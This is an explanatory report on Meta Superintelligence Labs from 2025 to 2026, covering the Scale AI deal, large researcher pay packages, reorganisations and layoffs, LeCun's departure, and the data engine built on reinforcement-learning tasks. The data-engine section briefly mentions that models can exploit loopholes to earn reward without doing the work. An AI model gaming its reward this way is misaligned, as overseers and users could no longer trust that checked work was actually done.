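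Wang would also have more authority than an ordinary manager because he reported directly to Zuckerberg, who had just spent more on the deal than Meta's free cash flow for the quarter, $8.5 billion. That made it easier for Wang to overrule the managers of existing teams, which mattered because Meta was in a hurry. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), held in July, Zuckerberg told investors that Wang was leading the overall team and that Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, was chief scientist. Zhao's appointment partly answers the objection to Wang, because it gave the lab a scientific leader who had worked on leading models.

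### Scale loses its customers

Within days of the first reports of the deal, Google was talking to Scale's competitors about taking over the work Scale did for it. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025. Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale, and Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave. Five people told Reuters that AI companies feared Meta would learn about their research priorities and plans through Scale. Scale said it remained committed to protecting customers' data.

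OpenAI also left, but the deal was not the only cause. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had already been reducing its work with Scale because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief financial officer had suggested that the relationship would continue. Google had also been looking for other suppliers for more than a year. Scale's biggest customers therefore had doubts about it before the Meta deal, which gave them a reason to act on those doubts quickly.

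Scale expected Google and OpenAI to leave, a person close to the deal told Platformer for *Meta looks for an AI reset*. Meta argued that its own sales team could make up the loss by selling Scale's services to other businesses. One investor doubted this, telling Newcomer, "There's not a future of Scale as Scale," but still thought the deal was a great outcome.

Scale struggled in the months after the deal. It laid off staff in July 2025, and Business Insider reported pay cuts and changes of strategy, citing contractors and internal messages, according to Briefly's *Dealmaking in the AI age is tricky*. Competitors also hired away employees. Some of Scale's problems predated the deal or were unrelated to it. Scale faced lawsuits from contract workers who said it had underpaid them, and Business Insider had found that it routinely used public Google Docs for client work.

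Droege turned Scale towards AI applications, especially for governments. In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale a $500 million contract for software that sifts data and supports decisions, five times the size of one it had awarded the previous September, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). In July Scale hired Francis deSouza, a former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive. The company expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, Axios reported in *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

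Demand for expert data grew rapidly over the same period, and much of the money went to Scale's competitors. Handshake, a careers network that began selling this work in January 2025, had hoped to reach annualized sales of nearly $100 million by the end of that year. By July 2026, Handshake, Mercor and Surge were each above $1 billion, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), which names the three as the market's established leaders and omits Scale.

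### What else Meta got for the money

The deal gave Meta some data. Two people familiar with it told Albergotti that a "big chunk" of the investment required Scale to do future work for Meta, in effect paying for that work in advance. But Meta recorded $13.79 billion of the total as an investment in Scale's equity, which leaves only about half a billion dollars, or 4% of the price, for everything else and makes a large advance payment doubtful. Platformer reported that Meta had also agreed to increase its spending with Scale dramatically, so much of the data work may have cost extra.

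This data would have done little to fix the data problems that SemiAnalysis described in Behemoth, because those arose in pretraining and Scale's experts mostly produced post-training data. SemiAnalysis first saw the deal as a response to those problems, but a year later Kan and colleagues at the firm wrote that Meta had spent the money "just to poach" Wang and the best people from SEAL. The SEAL staff gave Meta experience in testing models, which Llama 4's developers had lacked.

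Wang also brought his knowledge of what other AI companies had been buying from Scale. Those companies had reason to worry, but there is no public evidence that Meta received any customer's confidential data. The deal also did not deprive them of training data for long, because Scale's competitors were eager to take over the work.

Meta still owns 49% of Scale, but it has since built a large data operation of its own. In late May 2026 it announced a new engineering group in which about 3,000 people would create reinforcement learning tasks full time, twice as many people as Scale employed when Meta bought its stake. Kan and colleagues consider the group one of Meta's most underrated advantages. They credit Wang with leading the wider push for data, which includes recording how Meta's employees use their computers.

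## Recruiting researchers with packages of hundreds of millions of dollars

Wang was not a researcher and few of Scale's employees followed him to Meta, so the new lab needed people who had already built leading models, most of whom worked for competitors. Zuckerberg drew up a wish list and visited candidates at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

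In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Meta tried to recruit half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them declined. He was shocked at first that Meta delivered soup to people it wanted to hire, but he came to think that such gestures could work. He has since delivered soup to people he wanted to hire from Meta.

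By the start of August 2025, Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten, according to *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025). Meta hired fewer people from Anthropic. The two Jin and Hagey name, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, had both previously spent years at Meta.

### Three companies Meta failed to buy

Zuckerberg also tried to acquire whole teams by buying the companies they worked for. Besides Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's startup, he was interested in Thinking Machines Lab and Perplexity. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had started Thinking Machines in February 2025, and more than 20 of her OpenAI colleagues had joined her there. CNBC (2025) reported that Meta approached Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, before the Scale deal.

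Accounts differ on how far the talks went. None of the talks led to a formal offer, partly because of disagreements over price and strategy, according to a Verge article carried by Digitpatrox (2025). Jin and Hagey write that Zuckerberg offered to buy Thinking Machines and Murati declined. The accounts could both be right if he made the offer informally. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines, which leaves open whether it had been a few months earlier.

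Zuckerberg then tried to hire the employees. He approached more than a dozen of the roughly 50 people at Thinking Machines, and by August none had left. He did better with SSI, where he hired the chief executive, Daniel Gross.

Gross ran a venture capital fund, NFDG, with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Meta hired them both. Meta also agreed to buy out part of the fund, possibly for more than $1 billion, Palazzolo reported in *Zuckerberg Fills Out His AI Dream Team; Developers Are Cheating on LMArena*. The fund held shares in SSI and Perplexity, so Meta ended up with small stakes in two companies it had failed to buy, but without the right to see their private business information. As in the Scale deal, Meta paid for assets it had little control over in order to hire the people who ran them. The fund's shares were valuable in themselves, though, so the price was not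 purely a hiring cost.

### The eleven researchers in the memo

Zuckerberg announced the new division to staff on 30 June 2025, in a memo that Fortune (2025) published in full. Friedman would lead the division with Wang and run its work on products and applied research. Zuckerberg also named eleven researchers and engineers. Four of them, Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren, had signed with Meta three days earlier, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2025).

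| Name | Came from | Earlier work, according to Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | pioneered reinforcement learning on chains of thought; co-created the o-series reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | co-created GPT-4o's voice mode and o4-mini; led multimodal post-training |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | co-created GPT-4o's image generation; earlier invented image-generation designs at Google |
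| Ji Lin | OpenAI | helped build o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | inference, meaning the running of trained models; earlier spent 11 years at Meta |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | technical lead for Gemini's pretraining; led the early language models Gopher and Chinchilla |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | co-created GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3 and o4-mini; led a post-training group |
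| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, a voice AI startup | technical lead for Maya, Sesame's voice assistant; earlier a Google Fellow |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini; earlier built perception models at Waymo |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | co-created o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o; led the perception team |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | co-created ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3; led work on synthetic data |

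Seven of the eleven came from OpenAI, and most of those had worked on its reasoning models. Llama 4 was furthest behind in reasoning. Rae had experience in pretraining, where SemiAnalysis thought Behemoth had gone wrong. But Zuckerberg was advertising his recruits, and "co-creator" can mean many things when hundreds of people work on a model.

A year later, Kan and colleagues cited reports that Meta had poached at least 14 researchers by the end of June. That is compatible with Zuckerberg's list of eleven, which included only people who had joined in the past few weeks or were joining that day. He wrote that more would arrive in the coming weeks, so a reporter counting everyone who had agreed to come would get a higher number. Adding Wang, Friedman and Gross to the eleven also makes 14, but this is probably a coincidence because Kan and colleagues mention those three separately.

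### How good is the evidence on pay?

None of the recruits' contracts is public. The most credible figures are for named people who took the job. The best known of these recruits is Matt Deitke, 24, who had left a doctoral programme and co-founded the small startup Vercept. Deitke turned down an offer of $125 million. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Zuckerberg then met him and doubled the offer to $250 million over four years, which Deitke accepted.

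Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's AI models, is a similar case. Bloomberg, citing people with knowledge of the matter, first reported that Meta had offered him tens of millions of dollars a year, in a story carried by Fortune (2025). It later put the package at $200 million over several years, more than Apple paid anyone except its chief executive, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The two figures are consistent, since $200 million over four years, for example, would be $50 million a year.

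Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2025 that the "typical" offer was $200 million over four years, about 100 times what the recruits' peers earned. Later in the article they gave a range of $200 million to $300 million. They did not explain where the figures came from or how many offers the figures covered. Pang's and Deitke's packages both fit the range, so it is believable for the most sought-after people, but it is much less certain that it was typical.

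The most famous figure came from a competitor, OpenAI's Sam Altman. On 17 June 2025 he said on his brother's podcast that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", including signing bonuses of $100 million, CNN (2025) reported. He said the annual pay was even higher. Taken literally, the bonus and pay would total more than $500 million over four years, twice what Deitke reportedly accepted. Altman was trying to keep his staff at the time, and he said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg's list included seven former OpenAI researchers.

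Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told a staff meeting that Altman was "just being dishonest" in suggesting that everyone got such an offer. "The market's hot. It's not that hot," he said, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. But he also said that Meta was filling a small number of leadership roles and that people in those roles "do command a premium", so he was mainly disputing how many people got very large offers. Stone went further and said that Meta's pay packages had been "misrepresented all over the place". Zuckerberg also disputed the reports of nine-figure signing bonuses.

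Reports of offers above $1 billion are the weakest evidence of what Meta paid, because nobody is known to have accepted one. The most detailed report concerns Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines who had earlier spent about a decade at Facebook. He declined a package that, according to Jin and Hagey's sources, could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, given top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's share price. Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and pointed out that the value of any package depended on the share price rising. Patel and colleagues also mention billion-dollar offers that leaders at OpenAI turned down.

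### What is in a package

Technology companies usually pay senior people a salary, a signing bonus and shares. The shares are normally the largest part. The company promises a fixed number of them at the start, and they vest in instalments for as long as the person stays. It may also promise extra shares or cash for meeting targets. People who leave early often have to repay some of their signing bonus.

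A hypothetical $200 million package for a researcher might consist of $1 million a year in salary for four years, a $20 million signing bonus and $176 million in shares. If the share price falls by 25% before any of the shares vest and stays there, the package is worth $156 million. If the price rises by 50%, it is worth $288 million. A reporter could use any of these numbers to describe the same contract, and the highest would attract the most attention. Tulloch's $1.5 billion was also a best-case value.

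Leaving early makes a bigger difference. If the shares vested in equal monthly instalments, a researcher who left after seven months would have earned about $26 million in salary and shares, and might have to return part of the bonus. At some employers, no shares vest until the end of the first year.

Meta had an advantage over startups in recruiting because its shares are publicly traded, so employees can sell them once they vest. Startup employees usually hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, and may wait years for a chance to sell. Meta's packages, worth up to $300 million over four years, sometimes included far more liquid pay than other companies' slow-vesting options, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

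### Fifty researchers and the cost of the chips

Spread evenly, $200 million over four years is $50 million a year. For a team of 50, that comes to:

$50 million × 50 = $2.5 billion a year

TBD Lab, the group within MSL that Wang leads and that builds its large language models, also reportedly had 50 members in September 2025. Many of them probably earned much less than $50 million a year, so their actual total pay may have been lower. Chen suggested a far larger talent budget of "something like $10 billion" a year, but he was guessing at a competitor's finances.

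In January 2026 Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, mostly for data centres and the equipment in them. The $2.5 billion is about 2% of that. Zuckerberg had told The Information the previous summer that the very large amounts paid to the best researchers were "actually still quite small compared to the overall investment".

The comparison makes sense if better researchers get more out of the hardware. If the team costs 2% as much as the equipment, it would pay for itself by making the equipment slightly more than 2% more productive. But much of the equipment serves Meta's advertising and recommendation systems. If only a quarter were for the new lab's models, the researchers would need to make that share 8% more productive. That is still plausible, since the chips that trained Llama 3 did useful calculation at about 40% of their theoretical peak, and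 raising that to 44% would be a 10% gain. Avoiding one failed run the size of Behemoth would also save a great deal. The pay is justified, though, only if the recruits produce improvements that cheaper researchers would not have found.

### The case for paying so much

Altman gave one of the clearest arguments for such pay in August 2025, when he said companies were betting that only "a handful of algorithmic ideas" remained to be found on the way to superintelligence, and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could find them (Fortune, 2025). If so, hiring one of those people could matter more than buying another billion dollars' worth of chips. Zuckerberg also thought time was short and wanted Meta to act as if superintelligence would be ready in two to three years, as quoted by Siegler.

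The recruits also had knowledge Meta could use immediately. Papers rarely report failed experiments, but someone who has trained a leading reasoning model knows which ones failed, and that could save Meta months. Some of this knowledge was already public, though, because anyone could study DeepSeek's R1.

Zuckerberg told The Information that researchers came to Meta mainly for computing power and the freedom to build new infrastructure, according to Outlook Business' *Zuckerberg Says Autonomy & Access to Compute Power, Not Pay*. A small team with a very large cluster can run more experiments per person, while researchers at OpenAI had to compete for chips. Chen said that people there were "very creative" in trying to make backroom deals for them. He and a colleague ranked about 300 projects every month or two to decide which would get computing power. Zuckerberg had a reason to play down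 the pay, but Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) also found that top researchers cared a great deal about computing power and influence over what gets built.

### Mercenaries, resentment and too many stars

Altman made the opposite case to his staff in a leaked memo quoted by Neuron Makers. "Missionaries will beat mercenaries," he wrote, meaning that people who believe in a company's mission will do better work than people who came for the money.

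Several facts support him. Jin and Hagey found that OpenAI researchers who turned Meta down thought OpenAI was closest to building artificial general intelligence, and that some did not want their work to go into a product driven by advertising. In The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*, an industry source said that at least a few hundred people in the field could already afford to retire, so a company could attract them only if they believed in its vision and leaders. Chen said that OpenAI did not match Meta's offers dollar for dollar, and that people were happy to stay for several times less.

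Wang discussed the pay packages and his quarrel with Altman on the Core Memory podcast in May 2026, and tried to persuade the hosts that Meta could catch up with its rivals. If he is right, it would matter less whether people came for the money. The distinction between missionaries and mercenaries is less clear than Altman made it sound. Tulloch turned down a fortune, then joined Meta a few months later on terms that neither side disclosed. Anthropic was known for its sense of mission and had kept all seven of its founders, but a source told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about new recruits joining for the money.

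Resentment was a more practical danger, because some of Meta's hundreds of existing AI researchers would now work beside newcomers who earned many times as much. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, also warned that Meta's scientists might not welcome Wang, and noted that many had already left. The worry was reasonable, but the recruits' pay could not have caused the departures that began before the hiring spree.

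A team can also have too many stars. In a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams, published in *Organization Science*, high performers improved a team's results only up to a point, after which adding more made the results marginally worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) raised this as a possible problem for TBD Lab in *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*. The effect was small, however, and writing about companies is different work from building one model together. Shared work could make a clash of egos more damaging, but it also makes specialists in data, pretraining and reinforcement learning depend on one another.

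Zuckerberg thought a weak member hurt a small group more than a strong one helped it. He compared TBD Lab to a boat on which everyone has to contribute, and said one person not pulling their weight had a "huge negative effect".

### Counter-offers and early exits

OpenAI reacted within days. Chen told staff in late June 2025 that it felt as if someone were "breaking into our home", and the company began to recalibrate pay and devise "creative" ways to keep people, Goldman reported. OpenAI refused to match Meta but still had to spend more. Patel and colleagues counted this as a benefit to Meta, because even a failed offer could raise a competitor's costs. Startups founded by former OpenAI leaders could not offer comparable pay even after raising billions, Fortune (2026) reported.

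The first departures from Meta came that August. Ethan Knight left TBD Lab after less than a month and returned to OpenAI, a Meta spokesperson confirmed. Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal also left. Meta said they had belonged to the larger superintelligence organisation and had never joined TBD Lab, which The Decoder (2025) considered PR hair-splitting. The distinction does matter for judging the pay packages, at least in Agarwal's case, because he had come from Google DeepMind in April, before Meta bought its stake in Scale, and was not one of the summer's recruits. He wrote that he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk".

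Pang's exit was more serious. He ran AI infrastructure at MSL, and OpenAI pursued him for months, The American Bazaar reported. He joined OpenAI in February 2026 after seven months at Meta, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026). Mat Velloso, who had joined from Google DeepMind in July 2025 to lead developer products, announced his departure the same month, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*. Both left before Meta released Muse Spark.

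Other companies lost leading researchers too. In July 2026 Noam Shazeer, whom Google had rehired in 2024, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. By August, four co-founders of Thinking Machines had left within a year. Axios reported that some researchers feared AI would soon do much of their work and wanted to use their bargaining power while they had it. Meta's early departures were therefore partly due to researchers changing jobs across the industry, and there is no good count of how many of Meta's 2025 recruits stayed.

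### Later hires

Meta kept recruiting after the first wave, although it froze hiring in its AI division in August 2025 while it reorganised. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, joined, as did their former colleague Zhiqing Sun. Tulloch arrived late in 2025. Zuckerberg had failed to buy Thinking Machines or win over its staff that summer, but by July 2026 Meta had also hired Joshua Gross, Mark Jen and Yinghai Lu from its founding team.

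Meta's recruiting extended beyond researchers. In January 2026 it appointed Dina Powell McCormick, a financier who had advised two US presidents, as president and vice chairman to help it expand its computing power. In April it hired Pete Hoeschele, Anuj Saharan and Shamez Hemani from OpenAI's computing team. One of the three had quit by July because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure group, according to Kan and colleagues.

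Luke Metz, another former Thinking Machines researcher, joined in the last week of August 2026 and reports to Wang. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that he had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI early in 2026, making Meta his third employer that year. On 9 September, news broke that Tulloch was leaving after less than a year. In *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Albergotti (2026) cited a person briefed on the matter who said Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant.

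## How the lab was organised, reorganised and cut

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) to staff in a memo on 30 June 2025, after he had hired most of his first recruits. MSL brought together the Llama developers, the AI product teams, FAIR and a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang headed the division as chief AI officer, and the memo left the details of Friedman's job open.

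In the text published by Fortune, Zuckerberg described two parallel efforts. The existing teams would work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, updates to the models behind the Meta AI assistant, while the new lab would start research on models that could reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He said he would ask several people from the older teams to join the new lab, but he did not explain how the two groups, now in one division, would share chips.

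### A chief scientist and four groups

On 25 July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of MSL. Zhao would "set the research agenda and scientific direction", Zuckerberg wrote in a post quoted by Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025). He would work directly with Zuckerberg and Wang but report to Wang, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Taps OpenAI Hire as Superintelligence Chief Scientist* (2025). The American Bazaar reported Zuckerberg as saying that Zhao had already been the lab's lead scientist "from day one". LeCun remained Meta's chief AI scientist, but Zhao now led the research behind its next models.

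Wang reorganised the whole division on 19 August, splitting it into four groups. His memo, quoted in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, gave each a different job:

- **TBD Lab**, under Wang, would train the large models and explore new directions such as an "omni model", meaning one that handles several kinds of data together.
- **FAIR** would become "an innovation engine for MSL", and TBD Lab would try out many of its ideas in larger training runs.
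- **Products and Applied Research**, under Friedman, took in the teams working on the assistant, voice, media and tools for developers. Wang wanted their research closer to product development.
- **MSL Infra**, under the veteran engineer Aparna Ramani, was responsible for infrastructure.

Friedman, Ramani and Zhao reported to Wang, as did most of Meta's other senior AI leaders. Wang admitted that reorganisations were disruptive but said this one would let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term". *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) describes Wang as trying to rein in a sprawling operation of thousands of people and mentions at least one team he reportedly shut down.

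SemiAnalysis had found that Llama 4's developers had competing research directions and nobody to choose between them. The new structure addressed this by giving one group control of the big training runs and making one person responsible for the science. FAIR lost the most in the reorganisation. Its leader, Joelle Pineau, had left in May, and in his memo Wang valued its research mainly for what it could add to TBD Lab's models.

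Meta's shares fell by more than 2% on the news but recovered most of the loss the same day. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, told Goldman that the team would need "a period of acclimation" before it could produce more competitive models. Mike Proulx, an analyst at Forrester, thought the constant changes were to be expected in such a fast-moving field and was not worried by them.

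Meta froze hiring that August, but by October TBD Lab was recruiting again and had hired Andrew Tulloch and Ananya Kumar, a research scientist at OpenAI.

### Inside TBD Lab

Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* describes a journalist's walk through the new lab in September 2025, during a visit to interview Zuckerberg. The lab was next to the desks of Zuckerberg and other top executives, in an area that required a special badge. Wang, Friedman, Gross and a couple of dozen researchers were moving between the desks, and the whiteboards showed plans that the journalist could not decipher. Employees from other teams have occasionally tried to sneak in, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge* (June 2026).

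*Meta's 28-year-old billionaire prodigy* (Roytburg, 2025) quoted Wang as saying that month that his lab had just over 100 people and that other labs were "like, 10 times bigger". Another report from the same month put TBD Lab at 50 members. Wang may have been counting more broadly, because he described a lab with product and infrastructure teams as well as researchers. By June 2026, the Financial Times also put TBD Lab at about 100 researchers.

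Zuckerberg called the approach "talent density". He compared building a model to a group science project and wanted the smallest group of people who could each keep the whole thing in their heads. A small group also needs less coordination, because 100 people form 4,950 possible pairs and 1,000 people form nearly 500,000. Zuckerberg also wanted few layers of management because he thought people's technical skills started to decay soon after they became managers.

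He also said that Meta had far more computing power per researcher than any other lab. He gave no figures, but a high ratio is much easier to reach with a small team. With 100,000 chips for research, a lab of 100 people has 1,000 chips per person, while a lab of 1,000 people has 100. Researchers in the smaller lab can test more ideas, or test them at a larger scale, without waiting for colleagues to finish. The comparison overstates Meta's advantage if it counts only TBD Lab, because MSL had nearly 3,000 employees that autumn and many of them also needed chips.

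Zuckerberg set the researchers no deadlines. He argued that they were competitive enough to put pressure on themselves and that a date six or nine months away would only push them towards a worse solution. Meta had just had trouble with schedules, repeatedly delaying Llama 4 and then Behemoth. The lab was still under time pressure, because Zuckerberg's memo had given it about a year to reach the frontier and his desk was a few steps away.

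Wang tried to run the group like a startup. He held regular happy hours with bubble tea and gave the AI staff presentations called "Vibe Checks". He also set up a new safety team, which Meta's staff call TBA, short for "To Be Aligned".

### The October job cuts

On 22 October 2025, Wang told staff that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs from MSL. Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push* (2025) reported that the division had nearly 3,000 people, so about one in five lost their jobs. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, which kept hiring.

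Axios, which broke the story, reported in *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) that Meta had concluded its older AI teams were too bureaucratic. Wang wrote that "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and that each person would have "more scope and impact". The American Bazaar (2025), summarising CNBC's coverage, reported that people inside Meta considered the unit bloated and that FAIR and the product groups often competed for computing power. Smaller teams would leave more chips for everyone else, including TBD Lab, though Wang did not give that as a reason for the cuts.

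Capoot (2025) reports in *Meta cuts 600 jobs from artificial intelligence unit* that at least some of the laid-off employees stopped work at once but stayed on the payroll until 21 November, and could use that time to look for another job at Meta. Severance was 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each completed year, minus the notice period, so someone with five years at Meta would get about 22 weeks' pay on top of the month's notice. Wang called the employees a "talented group" and expected most to find other positions in the company.

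A few days later, on 27 October, Meta moved Vishal Shah, who had led its metaverse work for four years, to MSL to run AI products under Friedman, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025).

It is hard to know whether the cuts made Meta faster. MSL released Muse Spark less than six months later, but the cuts had not affected TBD Lab, which built it. Their clearest effect was to shift power towards the newcomers, who had kept their jobs and were still hiring, while the group that had made the first Llama was shrinking.

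### LeCun leaves

LeCun, FAIR's founding director, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. The next month he co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris, and he is its executive chairman. AMI Labs develops world models, AI systems that represent the physical world and use that knowledge to plan. LeCun does not expect large language models to lead to superintelligence, but MSL was organised almost entirely around building a better large language model. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, although it did not expect to have a product to sell for about five years.

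LeCun's disagreement with Meta was also personal. Wang, his boss since the summer, was less than half his age, and LeCun complained that Wang had no research experience. He particularly disliked the idea of Wang telling a researcher like him what to do.

Zhao's appointment as chief scientist partly answers this complaint. Russ Salakhutdinov, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former vice-president of AI research at Meta, defended Wang. "Alex knows what he doesn't know and he's willing to listen," he told the Financial Times for its June article. He also thought TBD Lab had done a very impressive amount in a short time.

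Salakhutdinov's view matters because he is a researcher, but he did not address LeCun's main scientific objection. Wang could be an excellent manager of language-model research and still be leading Meta towards a dead end.

### Research, products and credit

Wang also disagreed with other executives about what the lab was for. People who spoke to the Financial Times said that in discussions with Zuckerberg and other leaders, he gave priority to better models, while some of the others cared more about releasing AI products quickly. At the Vibe Checks he talked about AI smart enough to solve the world's problems. One insider said colleagues, by contrast, were thinking about social media.

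Both sides had reasonable arguments. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on its apps, and investors wanted evidence that tens of billions of dollars in AI spending would pay off. Wang's side could point to Llama 4, whose weaknesses product work could not have hidden. Meta needed a good model before it could have good AI products, and its earlier models had been falling further behind.

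Wang's relationship with Zuckerberg is less clear. *Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang flags concerns over Mark Zuckerberg’s 'micromanagement'* (Storyboard18, 2025) summarised a December 2025 Financial Times report that described Wang as frustrated by Zuckerberg's close control of the AI strategy. Six months later the Financial Times wrote that Wang had "unusual autonomy". Things may have improved in between, as one associate said that Wang had a rough start but had since "found his groove". The two accounts are also reasonably compatible, since a lab beside the chief executive's desk can easily overrule other departments but has trouble ignoring him.

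Another dispute was over credit for Muse Spark. Months after the cuts, Wang suggested that his team had developed the model "from scratch". People familiar with the project told the Financial Times that the model used some of Meta's existing infrastructure, including code and datasets from Llama 4. They said Wang's remarks annoyed staff who felt he had ignored the Llama team's contribution.

Other critics inside Meta called Wang's leadership frenetic and thought he had exaggerated modest progress. Meta replied that his "record speaks for itself", and that in less than a year he had helped build one of the industry's strongest research teams and launched Muse Spark. The company did not address the complaint about credit. Most of the critics were anonymous, and some had left Meta, so it is hard to judge how widespread their views were.

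### Maher Saba's data engine

In March 2026, a month before Muse Spark came out, Meta created another AI organisation outside MSL. Maher Saba, a vice president who had worked on virtual and augmented reality, led the new applied AI engineering unit and reported to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an internal memo that called the unit "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster".

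The engine's main product is tasks for reinforcement learning. Kan and colleagues explain that a useful task includes an assignment, such as fixing a bug, a software environment where the model can work on it with suitable tools, and a verifier that checks the result. The task must be hard enough for the model to learn something but not so hard that it never succeeds. Engineers find the right level by having the model try a task many times and then changing the task. They also have to stop the model from finding loopholes that let it earn a reward without doing the work.

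This is slow. Mechanize, a startup that sells such tasks, pays software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each. AI labs are willing to pay at least $5,000 for a decent coding task. If 3,000 engineers at Meta worked at Mechanize's pace, they would produce:

3,000 tasks a week × $5,000 = $15 million a week, or $780 million a year

That is a rough guide to what Meta would otherwise have to spend, assuming engineers new to this work would do it as well as specialists.

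The unit reached that size in May. Meta had told staff in April that it would lay off 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce, on 20 May, and just before that date it said it would move another 7,000 to new AI projects. *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that Saba's team had around 2,000 people, with about 50 reporting to each manager. Managers had to tell those selected that the work was "a high priority initiative, directly from Mark". Nobody could refuse to move, and some employees called the process the "Draft". In return, Meta promised those selected that they would be safe from the layoffs.

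Kan and colleagues give the later figure of about 3,000 engineers, including 70% of Meta's new graduates and a significant number of senior staff. They describe the unit as newly announced in late May, but it appears to be the one Saba had led since March, now much larger. They estimate that it was in the same size range as Mercor, whose contractors worked about 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to roughly 4,800 full-time workers.

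Many observers thought Zuckerberg was keeping practical AI work going under Bosworth in case Wang's research failed. The unit's reporting line supports that reading better than its work does, because a stock of training tasks is most useful to TBD Lab, which trains Meta's models. The arrangement did leave Wang dependent on thousands of engineers who worked for another executive.

### Recording employees at work

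Saba's engineers were also due to use recordings of their colleagues' computer activity. In an April 2026 memo, MSL told staff about the Model Capability Initiative, software that would log US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites and occasionally capture their screens, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Employees could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work", according to the memo, quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026).

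Meta wanted to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A spokesperson told LeadDev that such models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers (*Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). The simplest way to use a recording of a worker's clicks and keystrokes is to train a model to imitate it. Kan and colleagues think the recordings are even more useful for writing reinforcement learning tasks.

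An expert who has to invent a difficult task often produces an artificial one. Kan and colleagues cite a test in which a model must write a travel itinerary from instructions more than 1,000 words long. In a real office, most of the difficulty would be finding the details in emails, messages and websites. A task based on a recording keeps that search for details.

Recordings also help with the verifier. Much office work has no single right answer, so the verifier is often a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model can draft most of the rubric from thousands of recordings of people doing nearly the same job, and a person then checks it and sets the weights. For jobs with a definite result, such as a correctly completed form, the recording contains the final state the model has to reach.

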